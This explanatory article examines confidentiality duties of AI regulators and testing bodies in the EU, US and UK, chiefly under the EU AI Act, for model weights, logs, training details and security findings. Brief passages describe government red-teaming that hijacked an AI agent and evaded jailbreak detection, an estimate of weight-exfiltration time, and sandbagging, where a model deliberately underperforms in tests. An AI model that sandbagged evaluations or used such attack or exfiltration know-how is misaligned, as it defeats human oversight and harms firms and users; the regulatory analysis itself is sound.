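# Confidentiality duties of national AI bodies that receive proprietary model information

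## What do national AI bodies receive, and how can a firm lose it?

National AI bodies are government organisations that test or regulate artificial intelligence. They need material that AI firms normally don't share outside the company, such as unreleased models and lists of a model's known weaknesses. Confidentiality duties limit what officials may do with this material. These duties come from secrecy laws, exemptions to public-records laws, contracts between firms and testing bodies, and the vetting of staff, and they differ considerably between the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. A treaty on AI would make the duties harder to fulfil, because a government might then have to pass some of the material to an international inspectorate.

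### The bodies and the treaty chain

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, request access to a model for evaluation and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Within each member state, national bodies called market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Much of their work is still to come because amendments to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

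The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Firms work with both bodies voluntarily, and in September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld access to Mythos 5.1 from AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

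No treaty yet sends such material abroad. One modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already covers commercial chemical plants, would work roughly like this:

1. A firm declares its large training runs and models to a national authority in its own country.
2. The national authority checks the declaration and sends some version of it to the inspectorate, the international body that checks compliance.
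3. The inspectorate compares the declaration with other evidence, and may send inspectors to the firm.
4. The inspectorate reports to the treaty's member states, some of which will be home to the firm's competitors.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that much of the checking is the same under any treaty. Someone has to identify which models, data and code a developer used, and then run tests on them. Firms guard all three. The researchers would prefer technical methods that confirm a developer's declaration without exposing the underlying material, but many of the tools they describe did not exist or had not been rigorously tested when they wrote. Without such tools, a treaty would depend on the people who see the material and the rules that bind them.

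### Four kinds of material

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the weights as the end product of that investment. A rival that steals them avoids that expense, and a hostile state also gets a model free of its owner's supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights could carry the same risks as openly released ones, potentially with none of the mitigations. It reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

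A rough guide to how long stolen weights stay valuable is the time until anybody can download an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The lag in hacking ability is longer, at six to seven months in October 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and four to seven months according to a British government analysis covered by Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These lags are all measured in months, whereas *AI Security Priorities* claims that theft could erase years of advantage. But they understate the loss in two cases. If a thief takes a model before release, the head start is longer. And as long as the firm keeps selling that model, a thief with the weights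 can search it for weaknesses without the firm seeing the attempts.

Logs are records of training runs, computer use or model use. A training log shows what the engineers tried, what failed and what they changed, so a rival who reads it can skip the failures. Logs of computer use show how many chips ran and for how long, which is what a treaty inspector would most want to know. Logs of model use may hold reasoning traces, the working text that a model writes before it answers. Rivals can use these traces for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let them move reasoning traces between models, which could make a rival model cheaper to build. No one seems to have measured how long logs keep their value,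 but a fair guess is that a training log stays valuable for as long as the methods it records.

Training details are the data, code, settings and methods used to make a model. They are valuable because they reduce the computing a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). This is a reduction by a factor of nearly three per year, so a rival whose methods are a year behind needs about three times as much computing for the same result. Stealing the training details closes that gap for every model the rival trains afterwards, whereas stealing the weights provides one model and, as the RAND report notes, some hints about the methods. Training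 details also lose value over time, since a method that halves the computing needed is equivalent to about eight months of the field's ordinary progress. The report's data on this trend end in 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

Training details are also the hardest of the four to contain. Weights can be kept on one guarded server, whereas methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

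Security findings are what testers learn about a model's weak points, especially flaws the firm has not yet fixed. An attacker who obtains them can use them to break in. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, creating an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the firm fixed the flaws within one business day. Other fixes take longer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a jailbreak (an input that defeats a model's safety training) that government testers found and that evaded the firm's detection methods. Anthropic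 restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. It doesn't say when it finished, but a redesign takes longer than a patch, and attackers can use the findings until every flaw is fixed.

### Trade secrets, confidential business information, classified information

Three legal labels can attach to this material, and they protect different interests.

A trade secret belongs to the firm. Under US federal law, nearly any business or technical information can qualify if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets three conditions: the information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it; it must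 have commercial value because it is secret; and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Most of what AI firms guard fits both definitions. In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, testimony to a US congressional committee, Villasenor (2025) lists algorithms, source code, design documents, the selection of training data and knowledge gained in testing. He also argues that a firm can own a trade secret it does not understand. This helps firms claim weights as trade secrets, since weights are numbers that no engineer can read like a document. A list of unpatched flaws fits less well, because its value to the firm lies mostly in the harm that secrecy prevents.

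Both definitions protect information only while it is secret, so one careless disclosure can end the protection. If an official puts a firm's data recipe in the annex of a public report, the official may be punished and the agency may owe damages. But once the recipe is common knowledge in the industry, it no longer meets either definition, and a competitor who learned it from the annex can use it freely. A firm can also damage its own claim by giving a secret to someone who has not promised to keep it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data submitted to a regulator, the US Supreme Court said that disclosure to people with no duty of confidentiality extinguishes the owner's property right. Disclosure under a binding duty does not, which is why Villasenor wants the government to expressly assure firms of confidentiality whenever it compels disclosure.

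Confidential business information is a wider class than trade secrets. It covers commercial information given to a government in confidence, including trade secrets. A planned release date could qualify even if it isn't much of a trade secret. Villasenor cites a 2019 Supreme Court ruling on US public-records law, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

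Classified information is different because the government decides what qualifies. Officials mark information whose disclosure would harm national security, and in the United States the three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) reflect how severe the harm would be. A firm cannot classify its own weights, however valuable they are. A classified file can also carry the other two labels, but classification serves the state's interests, and a government can declassify or share the file for reasons unrelated to the firm.

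### Querying, inspecting and copying

The risk to a firm also depends on how officials access the material. They can query a model remotely, inspect it on the firm's premises, or receive a copy.

With remote querying, the weights stay on the firm's servers, and the firm can record every request and cut the connection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed assessment of the remaining risks, drawing on 39 experts for RUSI, a British defence think tank. It rates the risk of model theft through queries as medium, because a patient user can train a copy on the model's answers, and the risk of jailbreaks as high. The ratings are indicative, and Google supported the work. The paper covers private evaluators and not government regulators, but the technical risks should apply to both.

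Remote access can be extensive. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. Anthropic gave both testing bodies completely unprotected versions of its models, documented vulnerabilities and the live scores of its safety filters. Neither firm mentions transferring model weights.

On the firm's premises, inspectors can examine weights and code on machines that the firm controls, and the firm can block any export of files. This protects weights well but training details much less, because an inspector who has understood a method still knows it after leaving.

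Once officials receive a copy, the firm depends entirely on their security. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. They note that after Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A contract can require the recipient to destroy the copy afterwards, but the firm cannot easily check that this has happened.

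### Five ways to lose a secret

Publication is the most final way for a firm to lose a trade secret, because it ends the secrecy and lets everyone use the information. This can happen when an agency discloses too much in response to a public-records request, or when a test report includes a detail that lets specialists work out the rest.

An official can also misuse what they have seen by selling it or taking it to their next job. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human spying and weaknesses in a defender's own staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level.

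Outsiders can steal a firm's information from a national body even if no official is disloyal. Villasenor warned Congress that a government database of the measures firms use to protect their model weights would immediately become a prime target for state hackers, who could then use it to break into the firms. To show that such hackers might succeed, he cited an earlier breach of US government computers that exposed the data of 21.5 million people. His warning also shows that a description of a firm's defences can be as sensitive as a list of its flaws.

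Use of a firm's information for another government purpose is harder to detect, because nothing becomes public and the firm may never find out. For example, a competition regulator, or an intelligence service looking for unpatched flaws, may take an interest in the results of a model's safety tests. NIST says evaluators from across the government may participate in testing at CAISI.

Onward transfer occurs when the body that received the information passes it to another body or state. In the treaty chain, this would be lawful and routine. The risk is that the first recipient's duties do not automatically bind the next one, so the firm relies on a promise from a recipient it never dealt with.

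### An example firm

Take a firm with a model of one trillion parameters, each a single learned number. Epoch AI's database lists a model of that size, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the example is realistic. At two bytes per parameter:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

There are eight bits in a byte, so the file holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A one-gigabit line carries 10⁹ bits per second:

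1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours

A thief with access to the file and an unmonitored network connection could therefore copy the whole model overnight. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression designed for theft can significantly reduce the time this takes. A monitoring system can look for the transfer, though, because two terabytes is a lot of traffic to leave a building.

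The firm also holds training logs, a data recipe and a list of a dozen unpatched flaws. If the logs fill 50 gigabytes, the same line can carry them in under seven minutes. The data recipe, which sets out what the model trained on, in what proportions and in what order, is a few megabytes and takes a fraction of a second. The list of flaws is smaller still, and a person could memorise the worst of them. Both documents are too small for their size to protect them. Remote querying keeps the weights at the firm, but it doesn't protect a recipe or a list of flaws that an official has to read.

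## What must European authorities keep secret under the AI Act?

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires European officials who read the example firm's data recipe to keep it confidential. The article covers nearly everyone who applies the Act but sets no penalty for a leak. Penalties depend mostly on national law, and older EU rules on trade secrets and public documents determine what may still be disclosed.

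### When the duty began

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025 because Article 113 of the AI Act makes an exception to the general start date of 2 August 2026. Some online versions of the Act incorrectly give the general date for Article 78.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended other dates in Article 113 but did not change the wording or start date of Article 78. National authorities will not have much to keep secret at first, because the postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, begin only on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

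The amendments also gave the AI Office new powers over some AI systems, with separate confidentiality rules. The Office may use information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act. A firm under investigation can see the Office's file on terms that protect business secrets, but the Office may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

### Whom the duty binds, and what they must protect

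Paragraph 1 of Article 78 binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that check certain high-risk systems before sale. The paragraph also binds any other person or organisation involved in applying the Act, which should include an outside expert whom an authority hires to read source code. All of them must handle information in a way that protects five interests in particular:

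1. intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
2. the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
3. public and national security
4. criminal and administrative proceedings
5. classified information

Apart from the commercial interests at the top of this list, which belong to the firm, these interests belong to the state. The state's interests can require an authority to keep information from the firm itself, such as plans for an inspection. *Recital 167* in the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's website, gives the purpose of the duty as trustful cooperation between authorities and doesn't mention making firms more willing to share.

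The wide list of protected interests helps firms with security findings. An authority has to protect a record of unpatched flaws even if it is not a trade secret, because publishing it could endanger public security.

Article 78 names source code but not weights, logs or training data, which must qualify as trade secrets or confidential business information to be covered. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, doubt that all training data will qualify. In their view, the legal criteria generally fit structured, bounded know-how better than huge collections assembled from public sources. If they are right, the example firm's recipe, with its choices and proportions, is more likely to qualify than the raw text it collected from the web.

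### Requests, security and deletion

Paragraph 2 governs what data authorities may request and how they must store it. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk of an AI system and to exercise their powers. An authority checking a hiring tool for discrimination can justify asking for test results broken down by sex, but it would struggle to justify asking for the developer's records of failed training runs. This limit matters because an authority can't lose data it never received. But Article 78 does not define "strictly necessary", so the firm and the authority may disagree about which data qualifies.

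Authorities must also have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity. Article 78 names no technical standard, and it does not require an authority to tell the firm about a breach. The same general requirement covers the example firm's recipe and its weights, although they need quite different defences.

Finally, authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The Act sets no fixed deadline and gives the firm no right to check that the data has been deleted. Deletion must also comply with other applicable law, so a national rule on keeping public records could delay it. The duty to delete applies only to files, so only the general duty of confidentiality covers what an official remembers.

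Article 78(2) refers to "authorities", whereas Article 78(1) also covers notified bodies and hired experts. A private testing company must therefore keep secrets under paragraph 1, but the cybersecurity and deletion duties in paragraph 2 do not clearly apply to it.

### Warnings and exchange between authorities

Paragraph 3 adds special rules for some files from police and migration authorities, including a security clearance requirement. Paragraph 4 is a broad exception to the confidentiality rules. It preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information, including across borders, and to issue warnings, as well as any duty to provide information under national criminal law. Paragraph 5 permits certain transfers to countries outside the EU.

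Exchanging information inside the EU has a limited effect on confidentiality because the authority that receives it is under the same duty. Warnings are harder to reconcile with that duty because they can reach the public. Suppose an authority learns that attackers can hijack one of the example firm's products through an unpatched flaw. A warning precise enough to help users might also help attackers. Article 78 does not require the authority to wait for a fix or to consult the firm about the wording.

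### Training data and source code

The duty of confidentiality applies when an authority uses a power to obtain information. Article 74 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the main powers of national authorities. Providers of high-risk systems must give authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' tasks. Access can be remote, through a software interface.

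Source code has more protection. An authority must give reasons for its request, and it must meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and audits that it can carry out with the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

If a credit-scoring system seemed to reject too many applicants from one region, the authority would start with the documentation, then run tests on the data. If the tests confirmed the pattern but could not explain it, the authority could ask for the code. Article 78 would cover everything it obtained.

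The authority can see a data set before the code that processes it, and on easier terms, even though a rival could gain as much from a carefully chosen data set as from the code. Neither the rule on data nor the rule on code mentions model weights, although authorities keep their general powers under the EU's product-safety law.

Authorities will also have little occasion to use their power to request source code at first, because the requirements that would justify a request are among the postponed rules. Even once those requirements apply, a high-risk system already on the market will generally fall under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

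### Model information from the AI Office

National authorities will mostly receive the secrets of leading AI developers indirectly. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority is more likely to investigate a smaller company that built a product on someone else's model, and that company may know very little about how the model works.

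Article 75(3) of the EU AI Act lets a national authority obtain model information through the AI Office. Suppose a start-up sells a hiring tool that runs on the example firm's model, and the national authority can't finish its investigation without information about the model. If it has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which enforces access. The Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, and the national authority must keep that information confidential under Article 78.

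The AI Office filters the information by deciding what is relevant, but the paragraph includes no step for the example firm to object to the transfer. If authorities in five countries investigate products that run on the same model, the firm's information could end up with authorities in all five.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Equality bodies and similar organisations can also obtain information when they need it to fulfil their mandates. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 77 has required them to send their requests to the market surveillance authority. The authority must give them access to the documentation, first obtaining it where necessary from the provider or the organisation using the system. The bodies that receive the documentation must comply with Article 78 because they are involved in applying the Act.

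A single channel is probably better for firms, because one authority knows which information each body has received. But Article 77 covers "any information or documentation" created or maintained under the Act and does not repeat the conditions for source code, so it is unclear whether an authority could give an equality body code that it already holds. These bodies can also still use any powers they have under other laws to approach firms directly, in which case those laws would presumably set the secrecy rules.

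Some information is shared without a request. When a provider reports a serious incident involving fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform these bodies, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's reproduction of this part of the Act. Article 74 also requires market surveillance authorities to report every year to the Commission and to national competition authorities any information that might be of interest under competition law. Authorities that supervise certain banks should likewise pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank. A competition authority may therefore learn from documents that a firm handed over for a safety check, without anyone breaking the confidentiality rules.

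### What national law decides

Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". The law of each of the 27 member states therefore determines whether a leak by an official is a crime, how long the duty lasts after the official leaves the job, and when the state owes compensation. The Act's own penalties apply to operators, meaning the companies and other organisations that supply or use AI systems, so they do not cover an authority that loses a firm's secrets.

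The EU's Trade Secrets Directive harmonises civil remedies, such as court orders and damages, but does not create a common confidentiality duty for officials. Its preamble confirms that authorities remain bound by whatever confidentiality duties they already had under EU or national law.

Under section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code, for example, public officials who disclose without authorisation a business or trade secret they learned through their office face up to one year in prison or a fine. The maximum prison term rises to two years if the official acted for payment or intended to enrich or harm someone. Under section 204, an official who exploits such a secret commercially also faces up to two years.

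Two features of the German rule weaken it for AI firms. It punishes only intentional disclosure, so an official who carelessly leaves a laptop on a train does not commit this offence. Prosecutors also generally act only if the victim files a complaint, and a firm might never discover that its data recipe had reached a competitor. The maximum penalty is small compared with the value of the information, though losing their career probably deters most civil servants more than the sentence does.

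### Exceptions for journalists and whistleblowers

Article 78 does not require authorities to protect trade secrets in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. In these cases, a court must dismiss a trade secret owner's claim against the person who acquired, used or disclosed the information. Chapter II of the directive, *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, extends these exceptions to people who exercise freedom of expression and information, including the media; people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they act to protect the general public interest; and workers who inform their representatives. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes a further exception for protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

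If an official finds evidence in the example firm's logs that the firm hid a dangerous test result from the AI Office, and gives that evidence to a newspaper, the firm might sue. The whistleblowing exception should defeat the claim if the official acted in the public interest. According to the directive's preamble, the exception covers a disclosure only insofar as it reveals directly relevant misconduct, so it would not excuse publishing the whole data recipe along with the test result. Courts may also protect someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that the disclosure qualified.

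The official would still be taking a risk. The exception in Article 78 covers only the firm's commercial interests, not the other four interests listed. A leak that damaged a continuing investigation could therefore breach the duty even if the trade secret claim failed. The directive also does not settle whether the official has committed a crime under national law.

The EU Trade Secrets Directive gives firms no ground for withholding information from regulators. Under Article 1, it does not affect rules that require trade secret holders in the EU to disclose information to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest.

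### Public access to documents

Journalists, competitors and campaign groups can also request documents. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by EU institutions, including those that came from companies. Institutions must refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. National authorities follow their own countries' access laws, so the same document could be easier to obtain in one country than in another.

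In the leading case on company documents, third parties asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for toxicology reports and a clinical study report from the applications for two drugs it had approved. The agency decided to release the reports with some passages removed. PTC Therapeutics and the other companies argued that the law should presume such reports confidential in their entirety. The law firm Plesner reported in *EU Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsoeg* (2020) that the Advocate General, an adviser to the court, had supported a general presumption.

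The court ruled against the companies. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), an institution may presume that a category of documents is confidential, but it can always choose to examine each document instead. A company that objects to disclosure must identify the passages it wants withheld and explain how releasing them would specifically and actually harm its interests. A general claim that somebody might misuse the data is not enough.

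The court also judged the agency's decision on the information the agency had when it decided. PTC had not given the necessary explanations by then, and later witness statements could not make up for that.

The same reasoning should apply to documents that the AI Office holds. A firm that stamps "confidential" on every page of a training log would repeat PTC's mistake. It would do better to mark the lines that reveal a method and explain how a rival could use them. Releasing model weights would obviously cause harm, and the Office seems very unlikely to do so. Disclosure of evaluation reports is a more realistic worry, because they mix results of public interest with details about how a model works. The Office can also refuse access to protect an open investigation, but that reason is weaker once the investigation closes.

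### Trade secrets that a customer asks to see

People can also seek information that a firm considers secret through their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, rated her credit as insufficient. She used her right of access to ask how the assessment worked, and the company replied that a trade secret protected the details.

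In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company had actually applied to her data, but not necessarily to the algorithm. The court reasoned that a complex formula would not be a clear explanation, and suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

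The ruling also requires a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court. That body weighs the secret against the customer's right of access and decides how much the customer can see. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian provision was incompatible with the GDPR because it ruled out access, as a general rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

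The ruling keeps an AI firm's full algorithm from the customer in most cases, but the algorithm goes to another authority, which may then release part of it. The case was about access to personal data, though, and the court did not interpret the AI Act.

### Does Article 78 protect firms too much or too little?

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci argues that the AI Act protects companies too much. Gauci says regulators may ask only for what is strictly necessary, and a company can often delay them merely by claiming confidentiality. Authorities would then have to go to court to see the material. Gauci wants companies to justify such claims within 30 days or hand the material over in a secure environment.

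The Act supports only part of this. Article 78 restricts what authorities do with information and how much they request. It does not let a firm refuse a valid request because the answer contains a trade secret. It also does not contain the statement Gauci attributes to it, that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". Gauci also reads the Dun & Bradstreet ruling as limiting secrecy more than it did. Article 74 does provide for remote access under security safeguards. Where the AI Office supervises a system, it can impose daily penalties on a company that ignores a binding request for information.

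Gauci's argument is more convincing for source code. A firm can dispute whether the authority needs the code and whether it has exhausted the other tests. Both conditions are vague enough to argue about for months, and neither Article 74 nor Article 78 sets a deadline for resolving the dispute. A well-funded company could therefore use the dispute to delay handing over its code.

Margoni and King, by contrast, argue that secrecy under Article 78 is conditional, because it is subject to the limits in the Trade Secrets Directive, and that authorities should review it case by case. The company would have to substantiate its claim, and the authority would decide and record its reasons. They propose this as a model for the AI Act and suggest that it may already exist there in some form. The two court rulings are consistent with this approach, since in neither was a company's own label decisive.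 But Article 78 does not set out the procedure Margoni and King describe, so a regulator that wanted to follow it would have to build much of it from other law.

Businesses have complained that the law protects secrets too weakly. In *Trade secrets* (2016), published shortly before the EU adopted the Trade Secrets Directive, the German industry and employers' associations BDI and BDA called the directive's protection of informants "unduly strong". They were objecting to its whistleblowing exception, which Article 78 later took over. The objection seems overstated when applied to Article 78, because the exception requires a public-interest purpose and relevant misconduct, and so poses little risk to a firm that has done nothing wrong.

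The rest of the article gives firms better reasons for concern. A firm's information can pass to several other bodies without the authority breaching Article 78, and if one of them leaks it, the consequences depend on the country where the leak occurred. The German rule at least gives a firm something to invoke against a disloyal official. If an official is careless or a hacker gets into the authority's servers, the firm has to rely on the authority's security measures, which Article 78 requires only to be "adequate and effective".

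## How does the Commission protect a model it inspects?

The European Commission protects an inspected model mainly by binding the people who see it to secrecy. Its 2026 rules on model evaluations allow access even to the model weights but put few technical limits on that access. The rules do not specify whether inspectors may copy the weights, and they allow the Commission to require a firm to switch off its logging.

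### Why the Commission inspects general-purpose models

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. The reason given in the Act's preamble is to concentrate expertise at EU level. Otherwise 27 national bodies would compete for the few people who can test a leading model. Firms also benefit from having a single inspector, because each additional login or copy is another opportunity for a leak. National authorities can still ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own cases.

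Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that providers must keep on their models, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation covers training methods, the main design choices and the origin of the training data. The Commission could therefore obtain much of the example firm's data recipe without inspecting the model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the article lets the Commission test the model itself if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the firm about its internal tests and safeguards.

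CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, argued that the Commission should access a model only as a last resort. Article 92 supports this for compliance checks, where it allows access only if the documents are insufficient, but it sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk.

A firm that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers outside the voluntary Code of Practice may face more requests for information and model access, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft committed to the code, while Meta declined.

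### From the decision to the access

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final text on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

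If the AI Office wanted to evaluate the example firm's model, the Commission would adopt a decision setting out the technical means of access, the components it wants to access, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can set minimum connection speeds so that the firm can't obstruct the tests with a slow connection. The firm must then provide access without undue delay and without constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation.

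The regulation lists several forms of access:

- queries through an application programming interface (API), the channel that software uses to send requests to a model
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during interaction with the model

Access can also include everything the firm's employees can reach. The business association AI & Partners objected that this standard depends on the provider, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The objection is fair. If a firm lets hundreds of engineers open its weights, it will struggle to argue that a Commission inspector should not have access. A firm with strict internal controls has a better case for narrow access, but the list of what access can include isn't exhaustive, so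 the Commission can ask for more than the firm's employees have.

Inspecting hosting infrastructure is also difficult because many firms rent it. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, pointed out that a provider may have no legal authority to let inspectors into a cloud company's systems. BSA wanted the rule to cover only infrastructure the provider owns or controls, but the final text does not include this limit.

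### Can the Commission copy the weights?

The regulation permits "access to model weights" without mentioning copies. The Commission could try to require a copy by making this a condition of access in its decision. The firm could reply that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and that Article 78 limits requests to strictly necessary data. If inspectors can run the same tests on the firm's machines, a copy is hard to justify under either rule.

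The firm could challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but it would have to comply in the meantime unless the court suspended the decision. Winning the case later would do little for the firm if someone had already stolen the copy.

BSA wanted the Commission to remove weights from the list. It argued that weights let the holder retrain and repurpose a model, which no regulatory assessment requires. It also argued that governments with weaker security might demand the same access, and noted that the Code of Practice lets outside evaluators work through an API, on the firm's premises or in secure hardware.

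*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, supports access to model weights. Queries alone can miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Uuk cites the AI testing organisation METR, which acknowledged that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited access to information about the model.

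This example counts against BSA's claim that controlled API access would be enough. But it doesn't show that inspectors need to take the weights away, because they could examine the weights in a secure environment hosted by the firm, an alternative BSA suggested. The regulation allows this arrangement but does not require it.

### Switching off the firm's logs

The Commission may require a firm to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk welcomed this power because a firm that watches the tests could adapt its model's behaviour to them.

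BSA objected that without logs of what inspectors did, a provider cannot verify that they used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to maintain adequate cybersecurity, and that logging is part of this.

It is unclear whether the Commission could also make the firm turn off general network monitoring. This monitoring could reveal that someone was copying the weights, but it might also record the inspectors' activity. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log. If the weights later appeared online, the firm might be unable to show whether they had leaked through the inspection.

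A jointly agreed logging protocol, as BSA proposed, would solve most of this problem. For example, an independent party could hold the logs and open them only if a leak is suspected. The Commission could still agree to this in an individual case, because it can choose whether to have the logs disabled.

### What Commission staff must keep secret

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids officials and other EU staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, which expressly includes information about companies and their business relations. The duty continues after they leave their jobs.

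Article 17 of the Staff Regulations, the EU's employment rules for its officials, forbids unauthorised disclosure of any information received in the line of duty unless it is already public. The ban also covers information that isn't a trade secret, such as the date of an inspection. Similar rules apply to temporary and contract staff.

A former official must also tell the Commission about any new job taken within two years of leaving. If the job relates to the official's work during their last three years there and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission may forbid it or attach conditions. The Commission could use this rule to stop an AI Office engineer who had inspected the example firm's model from moving straight to a competitor.

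Disciplinary penalties range from a written warning to dismissal, with a reduced pension in some cases. A criminal prosecution would depend on national law. EU officials have immunity for acts they perform in their official capacity, so a prosecutor may first need the Commission to waive it.

Staff who discover wrongdoing can report it within the Commission or to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. If they do not get a timely response, the Staff Regulations also protect reports to certain other EU bodies, such as the European Ombudsman. This protection does not cover leaks to journalists, so an official responsible for one could face disciplinary action even if the firm's trade secret claim fails.

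### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, or through procurement. These experts are not EU staff, so the Staff Regulations do not apply to them. The implementing regulation partly makes up for this by requiring them to comply with Article 339 and Article 78.

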